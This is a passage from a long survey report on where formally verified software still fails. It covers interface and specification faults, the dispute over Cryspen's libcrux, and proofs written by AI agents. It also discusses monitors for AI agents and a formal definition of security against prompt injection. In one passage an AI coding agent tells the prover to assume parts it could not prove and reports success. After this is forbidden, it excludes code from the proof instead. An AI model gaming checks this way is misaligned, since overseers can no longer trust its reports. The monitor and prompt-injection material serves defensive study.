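One of the eleven was in the code that passed a client's commands to Verdi, which used line breaks to separate commands and spaces to separate arguments but did not handle line breaks inside an argument. A client could request a key whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would run both commands. Later answers were then matched to the wrong requests, so that a request for key1 returned the value of key2. Verdi's theorem covers what the servers do with a list of commands, but not whether the client meant to send them.

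Chapar had a fault that broke the property it was proved to have. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the interface code used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers another copy of A's first message, and the server applies it again. Client C can then read "Reply" under the second key but finds "NA" under the first, where "Request" should be. The theorem about the protocol is still true, because it applies to a model in which messages are never duplicated.

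Other faults in the interface code were more mundane. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Nine of the eleven interface faults made a server crash or hang, which matters a good deal for systems meant to keep running.

One of these eleven is hard to classify. When one Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while building the list of missing entries. The function that failed came from proved code, which Verdi's tools had translated from Rocq into OCaml. With unlimited memory, it would have returned the right list. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the fault to the environment in which the code ran and count it with the interface code, but a stricter reader could count it against the verified core.

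The faults in the tools are perhaps the most surprising. IronFleet's build program ran Dafny on each file and read Dafny's output. When the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed the number of errors the prover had found on one line and reported the crash on the next. The build program read only the first line, so after a crash it accepted and built any program, even one that asserted "false". This could easily have happened in practice, because IronFleet's download included a copy of the prover with incompatible libraries, which crashed whenever it started. The faults were not in the parts of the tools that do the logical reasoning.

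The researchers found a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not regard it as a fault, because they had never meant to specify that repeated requests should be filtered out.

### What the proofs seem to have prevented

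For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of confirmed bug reports for four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. After excluding minor bugs, they had 555. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

It is encouraging that no protocol faults were found in the verified systems, compared with twelve in the unverified ones, but according to the study these counts should not be compared directly. The unverified systems are large products with many users who report bugs, whereas the verified ones were prototypes that a few researchers examined. The twelve protocol faults were also only about 2% of the 555 faults sampled from the unverified systems, so a perfect proof of the protocols alone would have left about 98% in place. Storage code accounted for 230 of the 555 and management tools for 160.

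Proved code should still have fewer faults than ordinary code, because a programmer's mistake survives only if a fault in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. Unproved interface code lacks this protection. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems, and the researchers found no faults in its interface code.

After the search, the researchers built tests aimed only at the unproved parts, which detect 13 of the 16 faults. Since they designed the tests with these faults in mind, the figure doesn't show how many new faults the tests would find elsewhere. Still, much of this testing seems to take little work compared with a proof, because the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines.

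### Thirteen faults in two cryptographic libraries

A more contentious case concerns Cryspen, a company that develops cryptographic software. Its library libcrux implements ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Both are recent standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's library hpke-rs encrypts messages to a recipient's public key.

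*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs in the part Cryspen presented as verified. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a security company. Later versions of the paper refer to Cryspen as CE Labs.

The easiest of the nine faults to follow was in fallback code. Some Arm processors have an instruction that combines two numbers and rotates the bits of the result, which speeds up the hash function SHA-3. For machines without the instruction, libcrux had a few lines of ordinary code that did the same job. This code passed on the wrong arguments, as GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* records, so SHA-3 gave wrong results. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use SHA-3 to stretch a short random seed into the many numbers that make up a key. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’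 Cryptography* (2026) reports that the same seed therefore produced different keys on different machines. No proof covered the fallback, and Cryspen's developers had tested on newer machines that never ran it.

A second fault came from a counter in hpke-rs. Each message in a session needs a nonce, a number that the sender must use only once with a given key, and the library derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter. According to RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories, the counter returns to zero after 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) in the version of the program that users run. The next message then reuses the first nonce, which lets an attacker forge messages or read their contents, depending on the cipher. The advisory rates the fault 9.3, or critical. The practical risk depends on the length of a session. At a thousand messages a second, the counter takes about fifty days to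 return to zero.

The other faults in unverified code included missing checks that published standards require. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and whoever verifies the signature must reject it if any of them is too large. The check in libcrux accepted some numbers that were too large. Symbolic Software (2026) reported this fault and a second missing check in the same code, and Cryspen fixed both within about two weeks. Another fault, in how different versions of the code ordered bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

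### A specification that disagreed with the standard

The four faults in specifications and proofs are of more theoretical interest. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* works through three of them in detail. One concerns a step in which ML-KEM expands a number that it had earlier compressed. Given a number x of d bits, the standard requires 3329·x/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A common way to round a division by N is to add N/2 first and then drop the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so the formula should be:

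⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification had 1664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹ in the formula for decompression. 1664 is correct in the formula for compression, which divides by 3329, and the author had apparently used it for both. For d = 4 and x = 1, the correct result is ⌊3337/16⌋ = 208, but the specification gives ⌊4993/16⌋ = 312. For x = 0, it gives 104 instead of 0.

The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that Symbolic Software lists. For d = 11, 1664 and 1024 are close enough that the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, so Symbolic Software slightly overstates the disagreement by claiming that it covers every input for all five values.

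The program used the correct formula, and only the specification was wrong. A proof that the program met the specification should therefore have been impossible, and in fact nobody had completed one. Proof tools let users "admit" a statement, which means that the tool accepts it without proof so that work can continue elsewhere. Cryspen's build settings admitted the module that should have linked this part of the program to the specification. A serious attempt at the proof would probably have revealed the error, which had been there since the first version of the file in August 2024.

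A second error in the specification has the same history. Although the program was again correct, the specification left out a conversion step in encryption and added two lists of numbers that were in different mathematical representations.

The third fault was a false lemma, an intermediate statement in a proof, about a function that extracts 12-bit numbers from a sequence of bytes. Such numbers range from 0 to 4095, but the lemma states that each one fits in a single bit. Someone had copied it from the version for one-bit numbers without changing the bound. Any full check would have rejected it, but by default the build skipped the proofs in a list of slow modules, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned them on. Cryspen's status page listed the file as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning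 that the tool had not fully checked it.

The fourth fault was in ML-DSA, whose proofs relied on a description of what each fast processor instruction does. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, the multiplication instruction was described as multiplying a number by itself instead of by the second number. The proofs took this false description as an axiom.

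### How much of the code had checked proofs?

These faults raise the question of how many of the other proofs anyone had checked. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly takes Kobeissi's side, only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code had its proofs checked. The post adds that the build accepted without checking every proof for NEON, the version of the code for the Arm processors found in most phones. If so, a user's protection would depend on their processor, and they couldn't tell this from the label "verified" on a library.

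Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's library with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of gap in both, but the two organisations managed them differently. Red Sky Alliance reports that Amazon describes its proofs as covering only parts of its libraries, checks them automatically after every code change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

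Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) lists the library's verified algorithms, with the processor family each proof covers, the tool and the running time. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a paper on the same library, explains that its proofs cover only fixed input sizes. Stating these limits doesn't make the code safer, but it lets users see what the proofs leave out.

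### Cryspen's reply

A week after the first criticisms appeared, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered them in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that verification removes whole classes of faults from large parts of a program and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. It does not make a library free of bugs, and users still have to trust the compiler, the translation tools and any unproved code. Bhargavan admits writing the faulty fallback and describes libcrux as young, in pre-release and only partly verified.

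The reply's best evidence is the record of HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. Tools turn these into 135,000 lines of lower-level code and add 1,800 lines of unproved interface code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found faults in the specifications. More often, users found faults in the interface code, even though it is only a little over 1% of the size of the generated code. For instance, there were faults in how it ordered bytes on machines that the developers had not tested. This account comes from one of the library's developers and does not give the total number of faults.

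Cryspen's attempt to verify libcrux also led to the discovery of a flaw in other people's software, according to Bhargavan's 2025 slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. The flaw, KyberSlash, affected several implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor, in which the time taken by a division could reveal secret information.

Bhargavan's most disputed claim is that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. In response, Symbolic Software publicly reported the wrong specifications and the false lemma. It also objected, correctly, that Bhargavan's reply addressed only two of the six faults then known and never mentioned hpke-rs, which contained the nonce fault.

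Whether the disputed claim was right depends on what "verified code" means. None of the three ML-KEM faults made the running program compute a wrong result. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, a post on a personal blog, supports this with independent tests. It reports about 181 million comparisons between five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, with no disagreements. So Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means code that computes correct results. But some of the code that Cryspen listed as verified had no checked proof, so its correctness came more from careful programming and testing than from verification.

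Bhargavan also writes that Cryspen reruns its proofs whenever the code changes. This is compatible with Kobeissi's findings, because a run can succeed without checking any of the admitted modules.

Cryspen's earlier descriptions were less careful than its reply. The 2025 slides call libcrux's ML-KEM and ML-DSA "formally verified", without saying that this applied to many, but not all, of the core modules. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the verified code included the check on oversized numbers in signatures. In February 2026, Cryspen began revising its documentation to clarify the limits of its proofs. In its *Security Policy*, it also promises a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs from that month onward. According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan later conceded to the news site The Register that the company "did not do great with these advisories".

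### When the proof is about a translation

Full checking would have caught the false lemma, but a second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines gaps that can remain even after the checker has accepted everything. Cryspen's programmers write in Rust, and a tool called hax translates their code into F*, where the proofs are done. The translation has 35 phases, none of them proved correct. If it changes the program's meaning, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs.

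Kobeissi built five small demonstrations that all compile, pass ordinary tests and go through hax without a warning. They are constructed examples of what could go wrong, not faults found in a released library. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of the five also passed full checking in F*. The other two failed because of an unrelated limitation of the solver.

The most alarming of the three uses a feature that lets programmers state assumptions. Part of a common signature scheme requires the program to set a certain bit of the secret key to 0. The demonstration sets it to 1 by mistake, and the next line tells the verifier to assume that the bit is 0. The verifier now has two contradictory statements, and because anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, it accepts every later claim about the function, true or false. The assumption does nothing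 in Rust, so the program still runs and its signatures are still accepted as valid. Agenra's automated audit for extra axioms, in the prototype by Shivakumar and colleagues, guards against a similar shortcut in Lean.

Another demonstration exploits a difference between two ways of compiling Rust. In a development build, the program stops when a sum is too large for its type. In the release build that users receive, the sum silently wraps round, as the counter in hpke-rs did. Hax models only the first behaviour, so its proofs allow for a correct result or a stopped program, but the released program can also produce a wrong result.

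The last of the three gaps involves ChaCha20, a cipher that repeatedly rotates the bits of numbers by set amounts. The F* library declares a rotation operation but doesn't specify what it computes, so the verifier cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15. This gap seems less dangerous in practice than the other two, because a cipher with the wrong rotations would fail the standard's published test cases.

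Hax is still useful. Symbolic Software confirmed by experiment that, for simple loops with fixed limits and explicit arithmetic, F* rejects code that doesn't meet its stated result. Some of the gaps are also easy to fix, and one needs only a one-line change.

A more ambitious remedy is to prove properties of the machine code itself, so that nobody has to trust the translation or the compiler. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for Signal's main library in *AlphaProof Code*. Their AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which cover properties such as the secrecy of the initial key exchange. The proofs still rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is a lot for a person to review. These lines include the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

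### A proved compression program

A small experiment from 2026 tested software that AI agents had both written and proved. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blog's author removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to an AI agent to attack. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing some 105 million test runs.

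Two faults were found. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives. No theorems had been proved about this part. A 156-byte file can have a header that gives the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program used that size without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, the largest possible n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 wraps it round to 23. The runtime therefore reserves only about 23 bytes, but the program can then read far more data into that space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A malicious ZIP file could trigger this. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 that existed at the time and any program that used the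 same function in the same way.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes.me treats as a success for verification. But this is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the unproved archive code had none of its own either. The theorem about compression also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not files that an attacker wrote by hand.

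### Why the faults cluster, and why nobody can give a failure rate

The four bodies of evidence differ in almost every respect, but they agree on where the faults were.

| Evidence | Interface and other unproved code | Specifications and proofs | Verification tools and runtime | Proved program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues: IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 11, including the stack overflow in code generated from a proof | 2 | 3 | 0 |
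| Kobeissi: libcrux, hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | Not counted | 0 |
| Bhargavan: HACL* | Most of the faults, no total given | 2 | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| kirancodes.me: lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 11 in the verified compiler CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, and its verified stages had none. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a case in which interface code in the verified file system FSCQ called the wrong function. Among the AI prototypes, the only comparable fault is the missing permission name in Mashin. It occurred where two subsystems met, and McCann notes that ordinary tests of each part and of the whole had missed it.

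The known faults cluster at the boundary partly because researchers looked there. Fonseca and colleagues did not examine the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so their study cannot show that those parts are sound, and the overflow in Lean's runtime shows that deeper parts of the trusted base fail too. But they did search the proved protocols for months and found no faults. The evidence that proved code has fewer faults than the code next to it is therefore stronger than the evidence that this neighbouring code has more faults than the rest of the trusted base.

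These findings don't give a probability that a verified system will fail, because there are few systems to count and nobody chose them at random. Cook and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, mention a recent survey that covers just 32 deployed verified systems. People had already reported a fault in libcrux before Kobeissi's first findings, and a search that finds nothing is less likely to become a paper.

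The effort spent looking for faults also varied, from eight months of work by a research team to a weekend of automated fuzzing. Fuzzing mostly detects crashes, so it can miss a program that gives wrong answers without crashing. It is also unclear what should count as one fault, since a fault that loses a customer's data and a prover shipped with the wrong libraries each count as one. The nine-year history of HACL* comes closest to a failure rate over time, but Bhargavan counts only the faults in the specifications, and most of the faults were in the interface code.

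## How can the proof be right and the specification wrong?

Symbolic Software found the wrong formulas in libcrux's specification because it had a published standard to compare them with. Developers who build a guard for an AI agent usually have no such standard, so they can check its specification only against their own idea of what the guard is for.

Specifications go wrong in at least four ways, and the guard for the /work folder can illustrate all of them:

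- The specification misreads the intent or the standard. The owner meant "inside the folder" but wrote "begins with /work".
- It omits a requirement. The owner also wanted a limit on how many files the agent could delete in a day, but nobody wrote that down.
- Useless behaviour satisfies it. A guard that blocks every request never passes on a bad path.
- It contradicts itself. One rule requires the guard to pass on every path inside /work, and another forbids it to pass on more than ten requests.

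These overlap in practice. Useless behaviour often satisfies a specification because somebody left out the requirement that the system should do its job.

### A monitor that refuses everything

Let F be the set of forbidden actions. A monitor receives requests one at a time, and either carries out the requested action or refuses. Let E be the list of actions it has carried out. A natural safety specification is:

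For every sequence of requests, no action in E belongs to F.

A monitor that refuses every request satisfies the specification, because the list E is then always empty and an empty list contains no forbidden action. Any proof checker would accept this proof, even though nobody would want to use the monitor.

The proof also never uses the definition of F, so it would still work if somebody had typed in the wrong list of forbidden actions. An unused definition is a useful warning sign in longer proofs too. If F is empty by accident, a monitor that allows everything satisfies the specification.

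An obvious fix is to require some useful behaviour. Shivakumar and colleagues do this in Agenra's search, where the user describes a useful outcome as well as the forbidden ones. If the search finds neither kind of outcome, it reports the policy as vacuous instead of safe. One useful run is enough to pass this check, so the policy may still block most ways of doing the task.

A more demanding owner could list a set G of legitimate actions and require the monitor to allow all of them. If some action belongs to both F and G, no monitor can meet both requirements. This conflict is inconvenient but not very dangerous, because nobody will be able to finish the proof and someone will probably investigate why.

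Contradictory assumptions are much worse, because they make it easy to prove anything. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. Two of Lean's ways of evaluating a program disagreed about whether a certain piece of text was empty, and the company's researchers used that contradiction to derive Fermat's theorem about whole numbers. The fault was in Lean itself, and its developers fixed it within days. Contradictory assumptions in a specification have the same effect, but only the people working on that project are likely to notice them.

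### The rule that nobody wrote

Agenra's early email policy omitted a rule about the source of the message body. The policy protected the private report, but it let the agent use its one email to send Alice unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore added a rule that the body must come from Sanitize, the tool that removes private fields.

The new rule also has a gap. It covers only the last step, so an agent can run an attacker's text through Sanitize and send Alice the result. Another rule closes this gap by requiring the input to Sanitize to come from the tool that reads the report, and it still allows all six legitimate orders of doing the task. The paper's main results use the policy without this additional rule. Agenra's theorems hold for all three versions of the policy, because they establish that the core enforces whatever rules it receives.

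A property can also be correct, proved and easy to mistake for a different one, as with Agenra's certificates, which cover the preservation of old workflows but not safety. Let A be the set of call sequences that the old policy allows, A′ the set that the new one allows, and B the set of forbidden sequences. Then:

- Preservation means A ⊆ A′.
- Safety means A′ ∩ B = ∅.

A new policy can be guaranteed to preserve old workflows by allowing everything, or to be safe by refusing everything, so proving one property doesn't establish the other. When the researchers compared eight versions of a deletion policy, four of the changed versions met the condition for a certificate but also allowed a forbidden sequence.

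### Two fields in the wrong order

AI agents now write specifications as well as code, so they can make the same mistake in both. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, including encryption algorithms and several network protocols. AI coding agents wrote all of it except a 1,800-line hash map. A human supervisor gave them strategic hints but wrote none of their code or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations, which are the individual statements, such as "this index is within the array", that must hold for the proof to succeed.

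The number of proof obligations is a poor guide to what the proofs establish. The proofs show that the code computes the right result for hash functions, the AES cipher and a few other parts. For every post-quantum algorithm and every complete network protocol, they mainly show that the code is free of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or using a variable before setting it. That doesn't show that the result is correct, since a function that always returns zero would also be free of run-time errors.

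Philipp lists four situations in which this proof layer was not enough. One involved FrodoKEM, an algorithm for agreeing on a secret key. It comes in several sizes, and one of its steps packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove accepted the code, which also passed the official test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs) for that size. Only the test vectors for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

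Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing specification" may be more accurate. The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so there was no formal statement about packing that the agent could have gotten wrong.

The agent's program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a similar fault. The standard derives each session key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

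where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that differs from key to key. The agent swapped H and X. Every proof obligation went through, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have understood each other perfectly.

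A proof that a program's answers are right also doesn't rule out timing leaks like KyberSlash. Philipp ran two timing tools on the code and made the agent keep working until the code passed. In the remaining case, which involved no fault in the software, the automatic solvers could not prove two true statements, about the order of bytes in ML-KEM and the order of bits in AES, so the agent proved them in Isabelle.

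The agent also found ways to avoid proving things. When it could not prove some of what the proof required for ML-KEM, it told the prover to assume those parts and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and forbade it. Later, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Banning all exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the code for network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

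This experience report doesn't count all the faults found, so it can't show which kind is most common. Philipp did not separately audit the generated tests, and an agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in the code, specification and tests. OpenSSH was a good check because other people had written it.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies should publish machine-readable specifications. With these, both the FrodoKEM fault and the SSH fault would have caused proofs to fail. They would help less with a policy on what one company's AI agent may do with the company's email, because no standard exists for that.

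### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

A specification is less likely to be wrong if the property it states is very simple, such as not crashing. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published results for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic's model Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. It then produced proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call into the libraries, do not crash under stated conditions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which apply to compiled machine code.

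Fuzz tests are a good starting point because their authors have already decided how to call the library and what counts as a failure. The project also found faults that ordinary testing had missed for years. One fault could make a program write outside its memory while decompressing a file. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

Anthropic emphasises that the guarantee is narrow. Each proof covers a particular property for certain inputs and under certain assumptions. The work so far applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, carry their own copies of all the libraries they need, and run on RISC-V processors in a model of Linux. Most phones and servers have other processors and so run different machine code. Proving that a program never crashes also doesn't show that it works, since a decompression library that always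 returned an empty file would never crash.

To verify more ambitious properties, somebody has to work out what the program is supposed to do, and this may be the harder part. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule the program should follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by attempting informal correctness proofs. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule, and eight when it had to infer the rule from the source code.

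Part of this difference must come from the hint, since telling a model which rule the bug breaks also suggests where to look. Models are also getting better at inferring rules. Using a different method, agent-based code review, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs without hints, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these results may reflect memory, because recent models recognised most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

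### Testing a specification

There are several ways to look for mistakes in a specification, although none can confirm that it matches what people want.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, test AI agents on 43 software projects, for which the agents have to write code and prove that it meets 2,705 specifications in Lean. An agent may fail because the task is impossible, so Vero also accepts proofs that the task itself is faulty. A specification S in Vero is a condition on a program p, so S(p) is either true or false. This makes it possible to prove three kinds of negative result:

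- The reference program r breaks at least one specification. In symbols, S₁(r) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(r) is false.
- No program can satisfy a particular specification S. There is no p for which S(p) is true.
- Some specifications conflict. Each has a program that satisfies it, but no program satisfies all of them together.

While building the benchmark, the researchers found several errors this way that they had missed in manual review. But these proofs mostly catch specifications that are too strict, because one that is too weak is easy to satisfy and therefore passes.

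One of Vero's examples, about a bank's ledger, shows how little a reasonable-looking specification can require. Under this specification, if an account does not exist, creating it must produce an account with a balance of zero. If the program's function for checking whether an account exists always returns true, the condition "if an account does not exist" is never met, so the program satisfies the specification no matter what happens when somebody creates an account. Other specifications would have to rule this program out.

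Agents in the experiment also took advantage of a more innocent omission, the lack of an efficiency requirement in some specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that was still correct under the specification.

Weak specifications are a particular risk when an AI model writes them after reading the program, because the model may just redescribe what the program does. Moon and Varshney therefore hide the program from the model that writes the safety property, which they call an information barrier. The result must then pass three checks. First, the files must be valid Dafny. Second, the pipeline removes the proof's content, and Dafny must reject what remains. If Dafny accepts it, the theorem requires almost no proof. Third, a model inserts a plausible error into the proof, and Dafny must reject that too.

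An empty guarantee still passed all three gates when Moon and Varshney switched off the barrier for comparison and ran the pipeline on an agent that retrieves documents. Their template for the safety property had no field for what this agent does. The model detected the mismatch and left the closest field blank. The property applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was automatically true, much like the guarantee for the monitor that refuses everything. With the barrier on, the model used the field to represent the agent's real actions, and the property kept some content. They propose also checking that each such field can acquire entries.

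A more direct test is to break the program on purpose. If the proof still goes through, the specification doesn't cover whatever broke. Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports another gap, in software that checks the answers of automatic solvers. AI agents had written and verified the software. An altered version, with the calls that end the program swapped, still passed verification even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected an answer. The proof had covered the decision to accept or reject an answer, but not the message printed. In the repaired program, the call that prints "verified" requires a proof that the answer is right, and the altered version no longer passes.

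In one such test, Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to their policies. Of these, 5 allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked useful work, 2 did both, and 7 produced invalid policies. The remaining 31 did not change the search's verdicts. Each of those may be harmless or may reveal a question that nobody thought to ask, and a person has to examine it to find out which.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also addresses agents that weaken a specification to make the proof easier. A human checks whether each specification expresses the intent, and separate AI agents search for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. The specification is then frozen, and software blocks agents' attempts to edit it, though an agent that finds it unworkable can report the problem with evidence. In trial attacks, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process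 failed to block attacks in six places, which Philipp then fixed. Freezing prevents later tampering, but Philipp acknowledges that it does not correct a specification that was already wrong when the reviewers approved it.

### What counts as secure against prompt injection?

For some goals, it isn't clear what the specification should be. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A proof that an agent is secure against this needs a definition of "secure". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) explains why the obvious definitions don't work.

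The classical definition of confidentiality is noninterference, which here means that nothing the attacker sees may depend on the user's private data. A user may want an assistant to answer meeting requests with the times when they are free, but noninterference rules this out because the answers depend on a private calendar. Somebody could list what the assistant may release, but each task would need a new list.

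An agent can obey a hidden instruction without being insecure. If the instruction is "send your calendar", for example, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol's solution is to compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both carry out the same plan, fixed before they read anything untrusted, and both have the same monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The definition has two parts:

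- An agent leaks the difference between two secrets, s and t, if there is a run with s and a run with t in which the attacker does the same things but sees different results.
- The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever it leaks the difference between two secrets, the reference agent can leak that difference too.

The attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that worked on the real agent. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent send it.

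With this definition, Dongol proves in Isabelle that a simple defence works. The first time the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call and never restores them. The theorem holds for every plan, provided that each injection is a single call and that the moment when the model follows the injection doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. The drawback is that an agent that can no longer send email can't reply to what it has just read.

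Under this definition, a monitor that refuses every call passes again, because it makes the reference agent just as useless. Removing a permission can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends a secret to the attacker with one tool, and an injection sends the same secret with another. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If somebody takes away the tool that the plan uses, the reference agent stops revealing the secret, and the agent counts as insecure.

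A more serious problem is that the definition can fail to account for how much an attacker learns. Suppose an agent's job is to say whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right. An attacker can distinguish any two PINs, s and t, by submitting s as a guess to the reference agent. Because the reference agent can reveal every such difference, the real agent counts as relatively secure even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, in which the attacker's input to the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets. The agent that sends the PIN does not meet this definition, but the defence of withdrawing tools meets both.

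The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. In the version used for the main theorem, Dongol compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between consecutive reads. An injection that sends an extra message only when a secret bit is 0 can therefore go unreported, even though any recipient could tell one message from two.

Some dangers fall outside the definition. An injection that makes an agent delete a database reveals nothing, so it does not count as a leak. The framework also excludes agents that choose each step as they go, as many current agents do, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. Dongol's results for 25 small example agents are still useful to designers. They show, for instance, that having a user approve the exact text of an email is safer than having them approve sending any one email, because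 an injection can use up the general approval before the user's own message goes out.

### A one-line statement

Mathematicians also have to make sure that a formal statement means what they intended, but they usually have far less to check. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function ζ that is closely connected to the prime numbers. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is:

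If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The Lean proof is 17 million lines long, but only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it have to match what mathematicians mean. Similarly, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's proof runs to 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits in a sentence: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

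Software specifications tend to be much longer than mathematical definitions. The projects in Vero average about 63 specifications each, and the proofs about Signal's library depend on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Few outsiders have a reason to read those lines, whereas generations of mathematicians have worked with the definition of the Riemann zeta function, ζ.

Theorems in mathematics and software differ in purpose as well as length. In mathematics, the theorem is what people wanted to know. In an interview for the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted that the Riemann hypothesis was true before understanding the proof. A software theorem, even a short one, is usually a means to something else. The theorem about lean-zip, decompress(compress(x)) = x, is also true of a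 program that copies its input unchanged, but people who use a compression program want smaller files.

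## Which assumptions about machines, attackers and surroundings fail?

Even when a specification expresses exactly what people want, the proof still assumes things about the machine, the attacker and the place where the program runs. Murray and van Oorschot sort these assumptions into three categories:

- Environmental assumptions concern configuration and deployment, so whoever runs the system can make them true. For the guard of the /work folder, one such assumption is that the folder contains no links.
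- Attack-model expectations concern what the attacker can do. The guard's proof expects an agent that can only send strings, but the computer's owner can't make an attacker keep to that.
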